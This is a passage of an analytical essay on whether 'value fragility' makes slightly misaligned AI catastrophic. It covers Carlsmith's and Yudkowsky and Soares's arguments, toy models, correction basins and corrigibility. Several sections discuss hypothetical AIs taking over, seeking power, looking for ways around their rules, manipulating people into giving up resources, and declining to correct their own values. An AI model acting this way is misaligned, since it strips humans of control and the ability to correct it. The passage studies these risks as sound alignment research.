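To check whether the arguments made A and B converge, the tester can add models with values far from theirs, and replace the arguments in some branches with bad arguments or with the same sentences in a random order. Suppose A and B begin 10% apart and finish 3% apart with the real arguments. If they also finish 3% apart with the scrambled ones, the content of the arguments made no difference. If they finish 9% apart instead, the content probably caused much of the convergence.

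Even then, the models might find the same arguments persuasive because they learned from the same books and websites. Models trained on separate collections of text, perhaps in different languages or from different centuries, would be a better test. If those models also converged, shared training data would be a less likely explanation, though all the text would still come from humans.

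## What an explanation of fragility would have to show

Suppose we ran every experiment described so far and found that optimisers with slightly wrong values usually lost most of the achievable value. We would know that fragility held for those agents, but not whether to expect it from a machine that nobody has built yet. To predict that, we would need to know why the loss happens. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith writes that he has yet to see the theoretical case for fragility worked out rigorously.

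### Six requirements

A good explanation would do the following:

1. Measure how different two sets of values are without using the loss. Otherwise the definition settles the question and there is nothing to explain.
2. Name the mechanism that leads from a small difference in values to a large loss. It isn't enough to say that optimisers seek out extremes, because an outcome can be extreme by one standard and still excellent by another. A mechanism also tells engineers which step they could interrupt.
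3. Estimate how common the bad cases are. A proof that some small error is disastrous is compatible with only one small error in a billion being disastrous.
4. Say how much optimisation it takes for a given difference to do harm. Real systems have limited power, so a result about unlimited power doesn't tell us whether the next system is dangerous.
5. Cover differences between people as well as differences between people and AIs. If an explanation applies only to AIs, it has to name something about AIs that makes the difference.
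6. Predict where fragility fails. Judges who mainly want to prevent suffering are a likely exception, so an explanation that predicts disaster for every judge is probably wrong. One that fits any result can't be tested.

### How the candidates score

The table gives a rough judgement of five candidate explanations.

| Explanation | Separate distance | Mechanism | How common | How much optimisation | People and AIs | Where it fails |
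|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Goodhart | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Omitted attributes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong trade-offs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Competition for resources | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow target | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

Extremal Goodhart has a sensible measure of the distance between two value functions, which is how well they correlate over ordinary outcomes. A tester can measure this without knowing the loss. But the argument rests on the assumption that the correlation breaks down somewhere beyond those outcomes, without an explanation of where or why. The theorems about rare, enormous errors provide one only for particular families of distributions. The experiments on reward models measured how much optimisation is too much, but only for text.

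The mechanism is clearest for omitted attributes. An optimiser takes resources away from anything its values leave out, and Neth gives conditions under which this is harmful. But nobody has measured how often a training method or a person's reflection leaves out something important.

The case of wrong trade-offs mostly suggests that value might be robust. Carlsmith mentions that Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to linear functions on convex polygonal regions to explain fragility, but he finds this insufficient. Presumably the idea is that a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, so a tiny change in the weights can send the optimiser to a distant corner. Suppose a person values 1.01*a* + *b*, a machine values *a* + 1.01*b*, and *a* + *b* can be at most 1. The person would choose a world with only *a*, and the machine chooses one with only *b*. The two worlds have nothing in common, but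 the person loses only about 1% of the achievable value.

Competition for resources explains why an optimiser wouldn't leave other people's share alone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI has many complicated preferences, at least one is probably open-ended, so more matter and energy would always let the AI do slightly better. Carlsmith replies that AIs may not have so many different preferences, and that an open-ended preference is only one reason to take everything, which other motives could outweigh. Competition isn't a complete explanation, because it affects agents with slightly different values and agents with completely different ones alike. It works best together with omission, since it explains why the missing attribute doesn't survive by accident.

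The narrow-target argument, from *No Easy Eutopia*, is the only candidate explanation that directly estimates how rare good futures are. In the paper's simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while the average is about 0.03. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

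But the model draws futures at random, and an optimiser with slightly wrong values can do much better than that. Suppose value is the product of the amounts of five goods, and the best plan spends 20% of resources on each. An optimiser with slightly wrong weights might spend 22% on two of them, 18% on another two and 20% on the last, which keeps 98% of the achievable value. An optimiser that ignores one of the goods gets zero value. In this example, a small target doesn't make value fragile unless the optimiser also leaves out a good.

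Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. If so, for someone whose values are linear in resources, a mostly great future would have to use most of the universe for almost exactly the right thing. This is closer to fragility but doesn't establish it, because a very good use can be rare even if slightly different uses are also good. Similarly, hardly any of the Earth's surface is above 8,000 metres, but a climber who stops ten metres below the summit of Everest is still above that height.

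*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model has no futures of negative value, although it isn't hard to imagine humanity producing one. A future can also score low without being bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that even our world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

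### Whether another person's ideal future looks worthless

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to humans. Extremal Goodhart, as he states it, doesn't specify how much values must differ for the problem to arise. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, but nobody has shown that this is enough to keep their values correlated under extreme optimisation. If the argument is as general as it sounds, another person's ideal future should look nearly worthless to you.

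Some examples suggest that small differences in values might lead to very different outcomes. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, often think alike and read the same blogs. But Carlsmith suggests that with unlimited power, one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would leave it empty. The classical utilitarians might also split over the best kind of pleasure. Even one person's values can shift slightly after a book or a love affair, so the argument seems to imply that you shouldn't trust even your future self.

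The usual explanation of why an AI's reflection would go wrong has the same problem. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't similarly correct a utility function. An AI that resolves its inconsistencies could therefore settle on any of many consistent sets of values. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans.

A defender of fragility could accept that people's ideal futures are nearly worthless to each other, or say that people are similar enough and AIs aren't. The second answer requires a claim about how the loss grows with the distance between values. Suppose two people typically end up 0.05 apart after reflection, while a person and an AI end up 0.20 apart. If the loss in percent is 400 times the distance, each person loses 20% in the other's ideal future and 80% in the AI's. The AI is then dangerous because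 its values are four times as far away, but a slight error would do only slight harm. If any mismatch loses everything, as in Yudkowsky's phone number analogy, each person loses as much in the other's ideal future as in the AI's.

If Carlsmith's more hopeful hunch about other people's futures is right, the most general version of the argument is wrong, and we might also learn something about AIs from the reason it fails. But his hunch is hard to check. People get along today partly because laws and rival powers stop anyone from rearranging the world to suit themselves, so everyday tolerance is weak evidence of what would happen if someone had that power. In his 2025 essay, he also grants that AIs differ psychologically from humans much more than humans differ from each other, which is a reason to expect different results for AIs.

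### Convergence and trade

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that people are unlikely to pass this test by coming to agree after enough reflection, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, Forethought expects the correct view to strike most people as strange, and they might refuse to act on it or even to learn what it is. If there aren't, nothing makes different people settle the open questions in the same way. They would need to agree on what wellbeing is, how to trade it off against other goods, and exactly how quickly returns diminish. They would also need to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give simple principles. Superintelligent advisers might not help, since people could choose advisers who share their assumptions.

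This makes exact agreement look unlikely, but it is necessary only if near-agreement isn't good enough. Forethought relies on *No Easy Eutopia* to show that near-agreement isn't enough. Someone who doubts that slight differences matter much can therefore accept that people won't fully converge and still be content with other people's ideal futures.

Forethought puts more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. Suppose most people can get nearly everything they want from the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other galaxies, each side gets a future close to the best by its own values. MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate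 to 5–10%.

Trade achieves less when everyone wants the same resources and nobody ever has enough. If two such agents split the universe evenly, each gets half of what it wants, the same as it would expect on average from a coin toss for the whole. They can do better if some outcome is good for both. In the 1,000-outcome world, the machine rates its favourite outcome at 1 and the humans' best outcomes at 0.9. If the machine chooses alone, the humans lose everything, even though the machine could give them the best outcome available by giving up only a tenth of its value. Values that are fragile when one agent decides alone can therefore be easy to reconcile when several have to agree.

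The humans still need something to offer in trade. Yudkowsky expects them to be too weak compared with superintelligent AIs to have anything. Trade also makes threats possible, because one group can threaten to create something that another group hates. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if groups carry out such threats, the future could be worse than nothing. It also warns that a few people could seize most of the power, or a majority could ban the goods a minority values most.

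### Values that are easily satisfied

If a small share of the universe gives you almost everything you want, it matters much less what other people do with the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that some views work like this, but they think few are plausible. If a view limits the total value of the universe, humanity's contribution is such a tiny part of that total that its value is practically linear in resources. A limit lets a small share give you almost everything you want only if it applies to the value humanity adds.

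Even then, it matters how the view combines good and bad. Suppose *g* star systems full of happy lives are worth *g*/(*g* + 1), and *b* star systems full of misery subtract *b*/(*b* + 1). One happy star system is worth 0.5. A billion happy ones and one miserable one are also worth about 0.5, because the happy systems together add almost 1 and the miserable one subtracts 0.5. An optimiser that overlooked a little suffering could therefore lose half of the achievable value. If you instead subtract the number of miserable systems from the number of happy ones before applying the formula, the same future is worth almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this second method easygoing but strange. It implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of happiness, adding one pleasant star system would make the future mostly great.

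Having values that are easy to satisfy also doesn't help you if the optimiser leaves you nothing. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give an AI such values too, if they are what keeps humans from being dangerous to each other. The AI might then have less reason to take everything, but one open-ended preference could restore that reason.

### Respect for what others want

An optimiser might care about other agents' values for their own sake. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for spending all its resources on its own goals, and proportionally less for spending part of them. It also gives a weight of 0.01 to a person's satisfaction, which is *r*/(*r* + 0.0001) if the person receives a share *r* of the AI's resources. The AI does best by giving the person 0.09% of its resources, which gets them 90% of what they want. A very weak preference is enough because the person needs so little to be mostly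 satisfied. If the person's values were linear in resources, the same AI would give them nothing.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats this kind of niceness as a real exception to fragility. But Carlsmith has some sympathy for the objection that niceness is a narrow target too. An AI that optimised hard for what it thought people wanted could be slightly wrong about what wanting is, or about who counts as a person. Human niceness may also have come from accidents of evolution that AI training won't repeat, although he thinks this is an open question.

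Respect for autonomy might avoid part of this problem. An AI that gives each person a share and lets them decide how to use it doesn't need an accurate theory of their values. It still needs to know who counts as a person and what counts as interference. Otherwise it might, for example, follow the terms of the arrangement while persuading everyone to give their shares back.

### Agents that correct their own errors

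The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI may only need to start close enough to what people want. An AI that wants to help people, and knows it may misunderstand them, has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. Its errors could then shrink over time, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. The set of starting points that lead to the same end is called a basin of attraction. Wei Dai and Steven Byrnes have also discussed the idea.

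The contraction ratio would be below 1 for every agent in the basin, and this is compatible with value fragility. If there were a basin, developers could make mistakes in an AI's starting values, as long as the AI corrected the mistakes before optimising hard.

But an AI looks for errors using its own standards, so it can miss errors in the standards themselves. Suppose its values start 0.10 away from people's, with 0.08 coming from mistakes it would discover by asking and 0.02 from a slightly wrong idea of what counts as a correction. It fixes the first part but leaves the second, which isn't an error by its own standards. If each 0.01 of distance removes 10% of the achievable value, people lose 20% instead of everything, but the AI doesn't know that its values still differ from theirs. An AI that treats its present values as final might not correct them at all, since changing them would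 make it less likely to achieve its current goals.

Carlsmith thinks that if humans converge on reflection, people should find out what it would take for AIs to reach the same values. He isn't sure that the characters of current AIs are far outside the human range, and he suggests that some may be closer to human ideals of virtue than many people are.

### Futures with many agents

Most discussions of fragility assume that a single agent controls the future. Many people expect a balance of power to help, but *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* says there isn't yet a very strong explanation of why it would. If one AI wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, dividing the universe among them doesn't help someone who values none of these.

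A variation on the 1,000-outcome world suggests one way it could help. Suppose ten machines share control, and each overrates a different worthless outcome. If they divide the universe equally and each does as it likes with its part, the whole universe is worthless to humans. Each machine also does badly by its own ratings, because it gets its favourite outcome in only a tenth of the universe and considers the rest worthless. Now suppose they agree instead to bring about the single outcome with the highest average rating. Each machine's favourite averages only 0.1, while the outcomes that humans consider excellent average 0.9. The machines choose one of those, which every machine prefers to dividing the universe, and humans get the best outcome available although no machine has exactly their values.

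This works because the machines make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same data and overrated the same worthless outcome, they would all choose it. The machines must also share most of their values with humans, which paperclip, staple and thumbtack makers don't. A tester could look for the effect by having several value models from the cross-scoring experiment choose a response together and a model outside the group score it.

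A reader of Carlsmith offered a different reason to doubt that other agents are a threat. If adding powerful agents with different values always made you worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for you. The reader doubted that anyone would be better off, even in purely selfish terms, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. Other people produce things, trade and invent. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are always harmful, but none of those 8 billion people can optimise the whole universe. Carlsmith thinks agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to rule everyone else.

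### Whether an AI needs exactly the right values

Even if value is fragile, a safe AI doesn't necessarily need exactly human values. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith reconstructs a general form of their argument. In this version, AIs built with anything like current methods will have motivations that aren't exactly right, so the world they want most will be basically valueless to humans. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create that world, so building one with these methods leads to a valueless future.

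Carlsmith accepts fragility for the sake of argument and concludes that nobody should use current methods to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, which would run the future without accepting human correction. Developers could instead aim for a corrigible AI, roughly one that follows instructions and lets people correct it or shut it down. He also points out that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take control from humans.

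A pessimist needs a different claim to show that corrigible AI would fail too. Carlsmith calls it the fragility of corrigibility. This is the claim that if one set of decision criteria makes an advanced AI safe, a slightly different set will probably lead to a catastrophic attempt to gain power, even though both produce the same behaviour in training and testing. He hasn't seen an argument for this comparable to the arguments for value fragility.

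He doubts it because rules can tolerate some error, as in his example of a slightly odd concept of honesty. He compares following a rule to recognising a cat, which takes less accuracy than creating the most cat-like image possible. Even if an AI with a slightly wrong concept of honesty tried to choose the most honest action possible, it might act oddly without trying to take over the world. Long-term goals are more dangerous because almost any of them gives an agent a reason to seek power.

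As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better short-term aim, but they expect it to fail. They argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those it was trained on, because it would have many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might increase an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it again at its new level.

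Carlsmith's proposal has its own difficulties. Companies will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and these AIs will have reasons to look for ways around their rules. An AI will break a rule that has too little weight when the stakes are high, but giving the rule too much weight may make the AI too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith also thinks that strange motivations make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs with such motivations to refuse power.

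The six requirements also apply to the claim that corrigibility is fragile. People who make this claim would need to say how often AIs that behave identically in testing later seek power in the situations they actually encounter, since almost any AI will behave badly in some imaginable situation. They would also have to explain why AIs already follow instructions fairly well in many situations outside their training, and why more capable ones would stop doing so.
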